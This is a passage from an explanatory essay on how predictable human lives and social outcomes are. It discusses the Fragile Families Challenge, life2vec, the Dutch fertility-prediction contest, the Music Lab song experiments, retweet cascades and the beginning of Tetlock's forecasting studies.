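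The table shows how each source of error in a forecast made at age nine would respond to three kinds of improvement.

| Source of error | Example | More intelligence, same data | More families | More or finer questions by age nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later events | Death of Bella's father | No effect | No effect | Slightly better odds |
| Features never measured | Lola's helpers | No effect | No effect | Less error |
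| Features measured imperfectly | Hennessey's answer | No effect | No effect | Less error |
| Too few families | The landlord's gym | Less error, if outside knowledge fills the gap | Less error | Possibly more error |
| Model of the wrong form | The same effect for the neighbour in every home | Less error | Little effect unless the model changes | Possibly more error |

The first three entries under "more intelligence" follow from the definition of m(X). Anything a forecaster could infer about a child from the inputs, however subtle, is already part of the group average. So if the inputs stay fixed, more intelligence can reduce only the learning error.

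A superintelligence could improve its predictions without data on more families mainly by using outside knowledge. If it already understood how grades depend on family life, it would have far fewer coefficients to estimate. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has such knowledge of the life course, and they doubt that anyone ever will. Their doubt is reasonable given the state of sociology today, but we can't infer from their interviews what a much more capable researcher might work out.

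Intelligence could also help indirectly, by suggesting better questions or finding other records, but that would change the inputs to the forecast. Making the forecast later would change them too. If an interviewer had returned when Bella was fourteen, her father's death would have been an ordinary input.

### Whether "irreducible" is a fixed category

Yan and Rahal object to the word "irreducible" for this reason. Error that a survey can't remove today may disappear once someone collects a new kind of data, and different kinds of error are shrinking at different speeds. They mention the analysis of children's essays, and epigenetic measurements (of chemical marks that affect how genes operate), which have only recently become feasible on a large scale. Lundberg and colleagues begin their abstract by asking why some life outcomes are difficult to predict. Yan and Rahal reply that this difficulty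 applies to information that is currently measurable, and that the same outcomes might become trivial to predict in future. They worry that the word "irreducible" will lead readers to see no room for policies that use better predictions to prevent harm.

Under Yan and Rahal's breakdown, only error due to chance in the process itself counts as irreducible. The errors for Lola and Hennessey would count as reducible, because someone could have measured Lola's helpers and Hennessey's home life. Bella's case is harder to classify because it depends on how her father died. If he died of a disease that a scan could have detected when she was nine, part of the error came from ignorance. If he died in a road accident, hardly any conceivable measurement six years earlier would have helped. Yan and Rahal accept that error due to chance grows with the time to the event.

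The two papers agree on the mathematics, so much of their dispute is about wording. Lundberg and colleagues count the inputs as part of the task, and they state that irreducible error can fall if the task changes and that more variables would lower it.

The word "irreducible" still misleads, as a study of lifespans shows. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* combined several algorithms to predict age at death from core sociodemographic characteristics, and reached an R² of only 0.013. Most of the remaining error may well be irreducible given those inputs, but few people would rule out reducing it with medical records.

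Yan and Rahal's criticism applies more strongly to how others have read the 2024 paper. The *Nautilus* magazine article *The Unpredictability of Life* (2024) described "a fundamental limit on our ability to foretell the complexities of life", which forty interviews can't establish. Lundberg made a narrower claim in the same article, that people shouldn't assume every outcome will become predictable as computing power grows.

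Yan and Rahal, by contrast, overstate how predictable lives are when they write that new data and methods are beginning to allow high accuracy. Wolfram's best model of education had an R² of 0.38, which still left most of the variation unexplained. It is logically possible that life trajectories will one day be trivial to predict, but Yan and Rahal offer no evidence that this is likely.

Most of the 2024 argument holds if "irreducible" means "irreducible given these inputs". The breakdown of prediction error is a theorem, as is the conclusion that intelligence without new information can remove only the learning error. Lundberg and colleagues also speculated that life outcomes in long-running surveys would usually be hard to predict, except over very short periods or where an earlier value of the outcome predicts the later one well. The results of Cantrell and colleagues for 484 outcomes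 fit that guess, at least within the same survey. The interviews can't support an estimate of how much error comes from each source, or any claim about the ceiling on prediction in principle.

### Evidence since 2024

The best later evidence on the sources of error comes from *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Dutch contest to predict who would have a child within three years. Salganik and Rahal are both co-authors. Adding people to the survey model's training sample brought little improvement beyond about 1,000, so a shortage of cases was probably not the main problem. What the survey asked about mattered more. When the team retrained two of the models without people's stated intentions to have children, accuracy dropped substantially.

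This supports Yan and Rahal's view that the right new input can raise the limit on predictive accuracy. But people plan many births and can report their plans, whereas Bella's father could not have told researchers when he would die. The team also simulated chance in conception and pregnancy, and found that it alone would prevent perfect predictions of births.

Several authors since 2024 have put more weight on later events. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes the Challenge's low scores to unobserved shocks over the six years and to sparse, noisy outcomes, and concludes that the choice of modelling technique is not the main bottleneck. This is plausible, but the Challenge can't confirm it because it covered only one time span. Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues (2026), in *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course*, call unexpected events "a likely cause" of unpredictability,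 which seems a fairer summary. They combine the prediction studies with sociological theories of luck and thousands of published estimates of how random events affect people's lives.

Such estimates could help settle how much events contribute. An event with probability p that changes grades by d points adds p(1 − p)d² to their variance. Suppose 3% of children lose a parent between nine and fifteen, and the loss lowers their grades by half a point. This adds 0.03 × 0.97 × 0.25 ≈ 0.007 to the variance, or about 1.5% of the total if grades have a standard deviation of 0.7. Accounting for the 81% of variance that the best model left unexplained would take more than 50 unrelated kinds of event, each as common and as harmful. With these invented but plausible figures, dramatic events like the one in Bella's life could explain only a small part of the total. Small events like Charles's term in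 the basement are far more common and might add up to more, but researchers rarely record them.

For the same reason, it is risky to treat everything a model fails to explain as luck. *Unequal Luck*, a preprint on education, proposes unexplained variance as an indirect indicator of good and bad luck, but that variance would also include the effects of helpful neighbours no survey asked about, of coarse answers, and of the model's own mistakes.

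In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) suggest that conventional methods may predict poorly because they ignore the order of life events. They developed a language model that learns from survey histories as sequences. If they are right, part of what looks like chance is learning error, which better models could remove without new data. The Dutch contest gives little support for this. Two of its entries were models designed to use sequences, one of them a language model, and neither outperformed an ensemble of decision trees.

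The predictability of people's lives also seems to vary by country. *Rags or Riches*, a 2026 conference paper, used the same kinds of algorithms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and South Korea to predict adult outcomes from early-life circumstances. R² was at most 0.35, often much lower, and varied substantially across both countries and outcomes. Some of this variation may reflect differences between the national surveys. But if even part of it is real, how accurately a given set of inputs can predict people's lives depends on how strongly their society ties later life to origins.

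## Predicting births and deaths from national population registers

People often explain the Challenge's low scores by saying that 2,121 families are too few to learn from. Research in Denmark and the Netherlands can test this explanation. Both countries keep *population registers*, linked records of every resident's address, work, income and education. Approved researchers can analyse these records under strict security and train models on data from millions of people.

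### life2vec

The best-known attempt is life2vec, a model that Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues trained on Danish records from 2008 to 2015 (*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, 2023). It is a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind modern language models, so the team first had to turn each person's records into something like a text.

Every record becomes a short sentence in an artificial vocabulary. A salary payment might become three to seven "words" for the job, industry, municipality and income, with incomes sorted into 100 levels. A hospital contact becomes two or three words, including a diagnosis from a list of 704. Each sentence also includes the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008. The first sentence gives the person's sex, birth month, birth year and origin (Danish or not), and the rest follow in chronological order.

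The team first hid some words and rearranged some events, and trained the model to fill in the gaps and detect the rearrangements. From this alone the model learned, for example, to arrange the 100 income levels in the right order. The team then trained it to predict who would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. They limited this test to middle-aged people, because few young people die and many old people do.

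| Model | Matthews correlation | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | 0.413 | 0.443 | 78.8% |
| Recurrent neural network (an older type of sequence model) | 0.369 | 0.395 | 77.8% |
| Feed-forward neural network (word counts only) | 0.340 | 0.345 | 76.8% |
| Logistic regression (word counts only) | 0.149 | 0.201 | 63.9% |
| Age and sex only | 0.059 | 0.161 | 55.5% |

The Matthews correlation is the correlation between predicted and actual yes/no outcomes, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect prediction. By this measure, life2vec did far better than predictions based on age and sex, and slightly better than the older neural networks.

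News coverage misreported the 78.8% figure. SiliconANGLE (2023) wrote that life2vec could predict "someone's time of death with an accuracy of 78%", but the model predicted only whether a person would die within a four-year window. The figure is also a *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of deaths and the percentage of survivals that a model predicts correctly. Tossing a coin scores 50% on this measure, and so does predicting that everyone will live.

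The published scores are consistent with about 7.6% of the people in the test dying, and with life2vec correctly flagging roughly 70% of those deaths while wrongly flagging 12% of the survivors. On those figures, two-thirds of the people it flagged survived. A death rate of 7.6% seems high for four years of middle age. If only 1.5% of people died, the same error rates would produce about eleven false alarms for every correctly predicted death.

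Balanced accuracy overstated performance even more for the team's predictions of emigration. Scientific American reported an accuracy of about 73%, but the F1 score was 0.13, which works out to about 13 false alarms for every correct prediction of emigration. Sune Lehmann, one of life2vec's creators, told Communications of the ACM that he chose death to capture people's attention and might have picked something like income had he known how far the story would spread.

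Savcisens and colleagues also looked at five people who died although the model had put them in or near its safest group. Two died in accidents, one of a brain tumour, one of cervical cancer and one of a heart attack. As with the death of Bella's father, how much of each miss was due to chance depends on the cause of death. A scan or a screening test might have revealed some of the illnesses, but would not have predicted the accidents.

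Savcisens and colleagues compared their results with the Challenge's and concluded that accurate individual predictions are possible with detailed enough data. The comparison is loose, because a death within four years often follows an illness that hospitals have already recorded, while few of the things that will shape a child's grades at fifteen are on record when the child is nine.

### Whole lifespans

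Lifespans are much harder to predict than deaths in the near future. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* predicted the lifespans of American men born in 1910 using only census records of their early adulthood, with an R² of 0.013. If their ages at death had a standard deviation of 12 years, the typical error would be only about a month smaller than if one predicted the average for everyone.

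Differences that matter can still produce a score this low, as in the earlier example of the tutoring programme. If the men were split into two equal groups whose life expectancies differed by 2.7 years, knowing each man's group would give an R² of about 0.013. The inputs contained nothing about the men's later health, so N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?* goes too far when it concludes from the study that mortality is "simply a highly stochastic process".

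Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Predicting Individual-Level Longevity*, compared 12 statistical and machine learning models on richer data, with more than 150 variables from a long-running survey of older Americans, including their habits, health history and finances. The richer data helped with ranking people by risk. All the models did this fairly well, and none was much better than the others, but most of the variation in lifespan remained unexplained.

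### The Dutch birth contest

Researchers can test the small-sample explanation more directly with births, because they have tried to predict them from both a survey and a full register. In the PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands) challenge, which Sivak and colleagues reported in September 2026, teams used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child in 2021–2023.

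In the survey phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 working models. Their data came from the LISS panel, a representative survey with more than 30,000 variables on subjects such as health, relationships, values and plans. Only 987 people in the training data had known outcomes, and the holdout data covered another 395. Twelve teams then worked with the registers, using data on about 4 million people for training and about a million for the final scoring. Some records went back to the mid-1990s. The registers also linked people to their relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates, but the organisers left out medical treatments and prescriptions for privacy reasons.

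| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers, demographic baseline | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Registers, best model | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Survey, demographic baseline | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Survey, stated intentions only | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Survey, best model | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

An R² of 0.35 or 0.53 is well above the Challenge's best score of 0.23 and the median of 0.03 that Cantrell and colleagues found for 484 outcomes. But the best register model missed 36% of the people who had a child, and 45% of the people it predicted would have a child did not.

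For both data sources, the best F1 was about three times that of a baseline using age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. This ratio overstates how much the teams added. The baseline flagged only people with a predicted chance above 50%, and few combinations of age and family situation reach that level, so it missed most births. The winning register team instead picked the threshold that gave the highest F1. R² doesn't depend on a threshold, and for the registers it rose from the baseline's 0.15 to 0.35.

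### Four million records against a thousand interviews

The F1 scores of 0.76 for the survey and 0.59 for the registers aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that a thousand interviews predict births better than four million records. Births were more common in the survey sample (22%) than in the registers (15%), and F1 tends to be higher for more common events. For example, a forecaster who catches two-thirds of all births and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else gets an F1 of 0.66 if 22% of people have a child, but 0.60 if 15% do.

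The survey's rate was too high because people with missing answers could be counted if they reported a birth, but only complete answers could show that someone hadn't had a child. Sivak and colleagues looked up the missing outcomes in the registers, which enlarged the training sample to 1,688 people and lowered its birth rate to 15%. The retrained model scored 0.68. When they also removed parents at random from the holdout data until its birth rate was 15%, the score fell to 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69), so on this measure the survey model had no clear lead over the register model's 0.59.

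The two sources can be linked, so the researchers also scored both models on the same people, those in the survey's holdout data. The register model had a mean squared error of 0.12 and the retrained survey model 0.09, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The survey model had a slight advantage because it was trained on people recruited in the same way. But the comparison gives no sign that millions of extra cases made up for the survey questions that the registers don't cover.

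### Asking people about their plans

The most useful of those questions were whether people thought they would have more children and, if so, within how many years. Sivak and colleagues combined the answers into one variable with nine categories and used it alone in a logistic regression, which scored 0.64. Only 38% of the 69 submitted models did better.

This regression's R² of 0.38 corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.11 on the survey's holdout data. The regression used one variable and was fitted to fewer than a thousand people, but on the holdout data it was about as accurate as the best model built on four million records.

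When the researchers retrained two of the models without these questions, the winning model's score fell from 0.76 to 0.65, and the score of a model that used all recent variables fell from 0.71 to 0.54. Answers to other questions could replace only some of the information that people's plans provided.

Some of the apparent predictive value of intentions, however, came from pregnancies that had already begun. One of the nine categories was for people who were already pregnant or whose partner was, and predicting a birth in early 2021 for them required little knowledge of their plans. Among the other respondents, people who hoped for a child within one or two years were considerably more likely to have one by the end of 2023 than people who gave themselves three years. Some of the latter may have started trying late, changed their minds or never found a partner.

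### More data and newer models

Retraining the winning register model on random subsets of the population gives the clearest evidence on the effect of sample size. The model scored 0.50 when trained on about as many people as the survey had and 0.59 when trained on all 4 million. Most of this improvement came from the first 100,000 people.

So the small-sample explanation is partly right. In this contest, having only a few thousand cases lowered a model's F1 score by less than a tenth of a point, and predictions were still mediocre with far more data. If the Challenge was similar, many more families would have raised its scores somewhat without making grades or evictions easy to predict. But it may have been different, because the winning register model used only about 100 variables, which a team had picked by hand, and a model that has to find the useful variables among many thousands needs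 more cases.

The survey's learning curve flattened at around 1,000 people, but it stops at 1,688, so we can't tell from it what 100,000 interviews would achieve. One experiment provides weak evidence that very large samples still help. Sivak and colleagues gave the survey model the predictions of a register model as an extra input. At first, the register model used only variables that the survey also contained. Its predictions didn't help when it was trained on 500,000 people, but they raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.65 when it was trained on about 4 million. When the register model could use all its variables, F1 rose to 0.68. With only 395 people in the holdout data, gains this small could easily be luck.

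Contestants also tried the approach that life2vec had introduced, but both winning models were *tree ensembles*, an established method that adds up many small decision trees. One team trained a transformer in the style of life2vec on 19 million life sequences and scored 0.57. Another rewrote each person's records as a short biography in ordinary language and trained a language model on these "books of life" (the model of Satish and colleagues mentioned earlier). It also scored 0.57, but the team credits this mainly to a tree ensemble's prediction included in each biography. Without that prediction, the language model did worse in the team's own tests.

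These results suggest that life2vec's lead might not have held against a tree ensemble, which Savcisens and colleagues had not included in their comparison. But they don't settle whether sequence models can find patterns that other methods miss. The language model had 8 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, and the secure computer limited each biography to about three pages.

Liu and colleagues report a better result for a language model, LifeSentence, on a different task. The model was given part of a person's survey history and had to predict the next event and the age at which it would happen. It got both right 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the next-best model. When the next event was a death, it predicted this in 29.8% of cases, compared with 10.3% for a tree ensemble. But in this task some event always came next, while the Dutch contestants had to predict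 whether a birth would happen at all.

### How much is chance

The leading register models tended to miss the same people. Among those who had a child, the best model missed 36%, and all five top models missed 21%. Combining models did not improve the predictions. As in the Challenge, these shared errors could reflect either missing information or chance. For births, unlike grades, medical researchers have measured some of the chance involved, so Sivak and colleagues could simulate it.

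1. They created a synthetic population by drawing repeatedly from 1,231 real women in the survey, keeping each woman's age, partnership status and intentions.
2. Everyone with a partner and a wish for a child within three years tries to conceive every month. Each simulated woman receives a random monthly chance of conception, which declines with age, and a random age at which she becomes sterile. Both come from distributions observed in real populations.
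3. Each conception leads to a live birth with a probability that depends only on age.
4. Women without a partner have no births. Women who have a partner but don't want a child have none either, except through contraceptive failure, which strikes at random. If a share s of all births is due to such failure, the number of these births is the number of planned births times s/(1 − s).
5. The researchers fitted a model to part of this population, using only age, partnership status and intentions, and scored it on the rest. These three variables and chance are all that determines births in the simulation, so they took the resulting F1 as the ceiling.

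Chance in the month of conception can affect whether a woman gives birth within three years. To do so, a woman who isn't yet pregnant has to conceive in roughly the first 27 months. She almost certainly will if her monthly chance is 20%, but if it is 5%, the probability is 1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75%, even before accounting for miscarriage. A forecaster who can't tell which women have the lower chance has to give the same probability to all women of the same age with the same plans.

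The ceiling depends heavily on s, the share of births due to contraceptive failure, which nobody has measured. An estimated 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but some of these result from using no contraception or using it incorrectly, so they may be partly predictable. If contraceptive failure accounts for 1% of births, the highest achievable F1 is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it accounts for all 17%, the ceilings are 0.86 and 0.88. Almost all of the drop is in recall, which falls from 98% to 83% for the survey, because no forecaster can predict births that occur at random among people who plan none.

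The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. Assuming 17%, chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception accounts for more than half of the survey model's distance from a perfect score (0.14 of 0.24), but less than a third of the register model's (0.12 of 0.41). Assuming 1%, it accounts for about a quarter of the survey model's distance and a tenth of the register model's. The rest comes from missing information, imperfect models and kinds of chance that the simulation leaves out. To reach the ceiling, the best survey model would need to raise its recall from 66% to at least 83% without losing precision. Over all five rounds of the contest, the teams improved recall by 8 percentage points.

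The real ceiling could be higher than the simulated one because some of the variation the simulation treats as random has causes in genes, health or the environment. Fertility tests might reveal part of this variation in advance. Sivak and colleagues accept this but note that a precise forecast would need data on single menstrual cycles and events inside cells, which are likely to remain unavailable.

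It could also be lower, and the researchers think this more likely. Unlike real people, their simulated people never change their minds, separate, postpone trying or disagree with their partners. Of 337 women in the survey who had a partner and expected no more children, 12 had a child within three years. The regression on stated intentions gives a rough idea of how much these behaviours matter, because it uses much the same information as the simulated forecaster. Of the people predicted to have a child, about 9% don't have one in the simulation, whereas 24% didn't in reality. Some of the people behind that difference may have had doubts that a better questionnaire would have picked up in 2020, while others may have unexpectedly lost a job or a partner in 2022.

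## Experiments on hit songs and online cascades

Each real life happens only once, so researchers can't observe how differently it might have gone from the same starting point. In an experiment called the Music Lab, researchers ran history from the same starting point eight times. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports on the experiment's website, where 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs and download them for free. The songs came from little-known bands, and a student radio DJ and a music editor who checked the list recognised none of them.

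Participants saw a menu of bands and titles and could play any song. After playing one, they had to rate it from one to five stars and could then download it. The website randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent condition, which showed nothing about other people's choices. It randomly assigned a tenth to each of eight "worlds", where the menu showed how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and received about 700 people, who couldn't see the other worlds.

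Researchers can measure the ceiling on predictive accuracy given the data almost directly by repeating runs from the same starting point, much as they can with table lookup. If a song does well in one world and badly in another, no forecaster could have predicted both results from the song and the audience's general tastes, because these were the same in both.

### How far the worlds diverged

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share, meaning its share of all downloads in a world. They defined the unpredictability of song i as the average difference in its share over the 28 possible pairs of worlds:

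uᵢ = (1/28) Σ |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ|

Here mᵢⱼ is the song's share in world j. A song that got 6% of the downloads in four worlds and 2% in the other four would score about 2.3 percentage points. For comparison, they split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times to measure how much shares differ just because each group is finite. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 if one song has all the downloads.

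The first of two successive experiments displayed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second listed them from most to least downloaded, which made other people's choices much harder to ignore. The table uses figures from Salganik and Watts (2009), *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*.

| | Random grid | List sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
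| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, independent condition | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In both experiments, success was more unequal and less predictable in the worlds than in the independent condition. Sorting the list raised unpredictability by about another 50%, though this difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06). Songs that were popular in the independent condition did better on average in the worlds. The best rarely failed and the worst rarely became hits, but there was little pattern beyond that.

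Salganik and Watts also calculated how much market research would help a music executive predict hits. If the executive predicted that each song's share in a world with a sorted list would match its share in the independent condition, the total error would be only 16% smaller than if the executive had guessed that all 48 songs would do equally well. In a third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants who each listened to about twice as many songs, market research reduced the error by 38%. A song's success in a world with one audience was almost useless for predicting its success with the other audience, reducing the error by 2% in one direction and increasing it by 3% in the reverse direction.

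A forecaster might have done somewhat better than these percentages by allowing for the way copying widens the gaps between songs. Salganik and Watts used the independent shares without adjusting for this.

### A copying model worked by hand

The usual explanation is *cumulative advantage*, in which early success attracts more success. Most people won't try all 48 songs, so they tend to start with those that others have downloaded, and some then download them too. The first few downloads depend on who happens to arrive first, but they influence what later listeners try.

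An urn with coloured balls shows how much difference this can make. It starts with one red and one blue ball, which represent two equally good songs. Each listener draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The first draw is even. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. After two listeners the possibilities are:

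- two red choices: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- one of each: 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3
- two blue choices: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

After three listeners, the four possible totals (0, 1, 2 or 3 red choices) each have a probability of 1/4. In general, each sequence of n choices with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. The probability of getting k reds in any order is the product of the two, which is 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n. After 1,000 listeners, red is therefore as likely to have 5% of the choices as 50% or 95%.

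If the 1,000 listeners had tossed coins instead, red's share would have been between 47% and 53% in about 95% of runs, compared with about 6% in the urn. Random differences average out when people choose independently, but not when they copy each other. This is also why a campaign's total effect can be predictable when people respond to it independently.

Red's share also settles down within each run, since the thousandth ball changes it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Anyone who watched only one run would see a stable winner and might well conclude that it was the better song.

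To represent a difference in quality, the urn can start with three red balls and one blue. Red then ends up with 75% on average, but blue still overtakes it in one run out of eight. Starting with 30 red and 10 blue keeps the same average, but each copied choice has less effect. The standard deviation of red's final share drops from 19 percentage points to 7, and blue hardly ever wins. The Music Lab results were roughly similar, in that better songs had an advantage but it became less reliable when social influence was stronger.

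In the version with two equal songs, a forecaster who knows the starting balls and the rule perfectly has an R² of zero. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the model assumes each draw is random. In the Music Lab, the order in which particular people arrived and what they clicked on took the place of the random draws. Someone who had known each visitor's tastes, and which world the website would send them to, might have predicted much of the difference between worlds. So Salganik and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the limits on prediction hold however much skill or information a forecaster has.

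The experiment shows a limit for forecasters who know the songs and the audience as a whole, but it does not establish how predictable hits are in principle. Exceeding that limit for a real release would take detailed knowledge of how each of many listeners will behave, and small errors about the earliest listeners could grow, as they do in chaotic systems.

### Predicting retweets

Martin, Watts and colleagues looked for a similar limit in much richer data from a real platform. After removing spam, they had 852 million tweets from February 2015, posted by about 51 million users, that linked to 100 popular English-language websites. They tried to predict the size of each tweet's *cascade*, the number of times people would retweet it, using only information from before it was posted. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on the first three weeks of tweets and tested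 them on the last week.

| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Content of the tweet, including how earlier tweets of the same link had done | well below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | nearly 0.2 |
| The user's average retweets in the past, added to the other user data | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

Adding content data to the user data did not appreciably improve the forecast, and the user's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the data together. As with most of the predictable outcomes in the Fragile Families survey, the forecast amounts to assuming that things will stay as they are. An R² of 0.48 is high for this field, but it comes mostly from distinguishing widely retweeted users from everyone else. The model would have been little help to a user who wanted to know which of two posts would spread.

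Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining error is due to chance, because adding more features barely improved their predictions. This is only weak evidence, since most of their content features, such as the website, the subject category and a topic inferred from the headline, were too coarse to distinguish a funny post from a dull one. The past success of the same link is a better measure of appeal, but adding it also helped little.

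The researchers simulated cascades to find out how much chance alone could matter. Their artificial network had 7 million users, a few of whom had very many connections. In each simulation, one user posts something, and anyone who shares it has a fixed probability of passing it on to each of their contacts. The researchers restarted the same post from the same user 1,000 times to measure the best accuracy a forecaster could achieve with perfect knowledge of the post and the user.

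That ceiling was an R² of 0.93 if all posts were equally infectious. It dropped to 0.60 if infectiousness varied by just 15% between posts, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for each post. Martin and colleagues think this is probably because more infectious posts produce larger and more variable cascades, and R² penalizes large misses heavily. Errors in the forecaster's estimates of infectiousness lowered R² further. In one setting, it was 0.8 when the error was 20% and below 0.6 when the error was 30%.

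If Twitter resembled the simulation, the best real model achieved between half (0.48/0.93) and four-fifths (0.48/0.60) of the possible improvement, depending on how much posts vary. The ceilings of 0.93 and 0.60 also assume that each decision to share is random. A forecaster who knew which followers were online and what they had just read might do better.

### Prediction after the start

Many claims that online popularity is predictable involve a different task. Researchers watch a post or video for a while and then predict how far it will spread, which Martin and colleagues call *peeking*. Researchers have long known, for instance, that a film's opening weekend predicts its total box office well.

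The urn shows why peeking is so effective. Before the first draw, the best forecast of red's final share is 50%. After n draws, the best forecast is red's current share of the balls in the urn, and its expected R² is n/(n + 2). This is 0.33 after one draw, 0.83 after ten and 0.98 after a hundred. The forecast improves without any extra skill, because the early draws that determine most of the outcome have already been made and anyone can count them.

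Early data can also help predict a song's success in the Music Lab experiments. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) used the experiments' data to develop algorithms for picking winners very early, based on a model of how influence builds up. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether a song's market share among the first 30 participants predicted its later share better than its appeal in the independent condition did. Early share was the better predictor when the list was sorted by popularity, but appeal was better when songs appeared in a random grid.

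Peeking is useful to a marketer who can move money to whatever is catching on. But it can't help anyone decide what to produce, and for events such as a sudden war there may be little time between the first signs and the outcome.

### Objections and later experiments

Downloading a free song is a trivial decision, and people may copy others less when they have more to lose. The Music Lab also had no advertising, reviews or radio, and participants couldn't discuss the songs. Salganik and colleagues expected influence to be far stronger in real markets, which would make success harder to predict. That seems likely for word of mouth, but forecasters can often learn the marketing budget in advance. A large budget doesn't guarantee sales, though. According to Salganik and Watts, the label MCA spent $2.2 million on the singer Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in three months.

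A more serious objection is that the best songs may eventually become popular regardless of early luck. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' popularity so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the best songs eventually recovered. Hashemi and colleagues also cite a 2022 reanalysis of the original experiment, in which Arnout van de Rijt found that the songs' popularity came closer to their appeal as choices accumulated. The urn model has no such correction for quality, so it probably overstates how long a lucky start lasts. But a song that flops may disappear from view before enough people have heard it to correct the error.

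Unpredictability also depends on how a market presents its products. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, describe a laboratory study that used only ten songs and found no effect of social influence. They attribute this to participants having time to try every song, so they didn't need to rely on others. They also cite experiments in which an item's position in the list mattered more than its displayed popularity. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) shows that in a mathematical model of the Music Lab, the market becomes predictable if the site lists songs by quality instead of downloads. A site's operator could therefore make the outcome easier to forecast by changing the order, provided they can measure quality.

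Epstein and colleagues repeated the basic design with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals. Visitors to 16 separate worlds voted for their favourites, and social influence again made success more unequal and less predictable. The support is modest because only 549 people voted and the researchers changed their preregistered measure of unpredictability. They also treated 24 pairs of worlds as independent observations, although each world appeared in three pairs.

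*Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected* (Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg, 2025) uses Spotify data to estimate how users influence one another's listening. It proposes that this influence can widen people's tastes and so lead to collective outcomes that their initial preferences wouldn't predict. The paper estimates the individual effects from real behaviour but simulates the collective outcomes, because Spotify's history also happened only once.

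In the largest rerun of the Music Lab, Hashemi and colleagues replaced people with 168,480 agents, each a language model with an invented persona. The agents chose among 48 new songs based on titles and lyrics. The researchers tested 13 models, each in its own set of worlds. When songs appeared in random order with their counts, all 13 models produced less predictable results than humans had. When the lists were sorted, results from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than those from humans, while results from models without a reasoning mode were on average more than twice as unpredictable. The comparison with humans is loose because the songs and the task differed, but it suggests that replacing human choosers with AI systems wouldn't automatically make markets easier to forecast.

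*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more optimistic result. Its experiments first measured how a single agent's decision to share a post depends on the content, how many accounts the agent follows and how many of those accounts have shared the post. With these measurements, a standard theory of cascades predicted whether a post would spread through a whole network, and what fraction of agents had to share it at the start for it to spread.

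This is consistent with the Music Lab. When many agents share a post at the start, much of the chance in their individual decisions averages out, whereas the winner among equally good songs can depend on a few early choices. The method also requires researchers to measure an agent's responses in many social situations, which is easy with a language model but much harder with a human audience.

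## Political forecasts by experts and by tournament teams

Researchers can't rerun an election or a war from the same starting point, so they study how predictable politics is by collecting forecasts of many different events and scoring them together. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this in a study that lasted almost 20 years and became the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began a series of forecasting contests, which Tetlock's team won. Many readers took the book to show that political forecasting was close to hopeless, but the contests gave them the impression that it was a skill people can learn.

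### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock recruited 284 experts on politics and economics. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's detailed review of the book, reports that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. Each question offered three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or economic growth might be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed. Most forecasts looked one, three or five years ahead, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on the longest-range questions.

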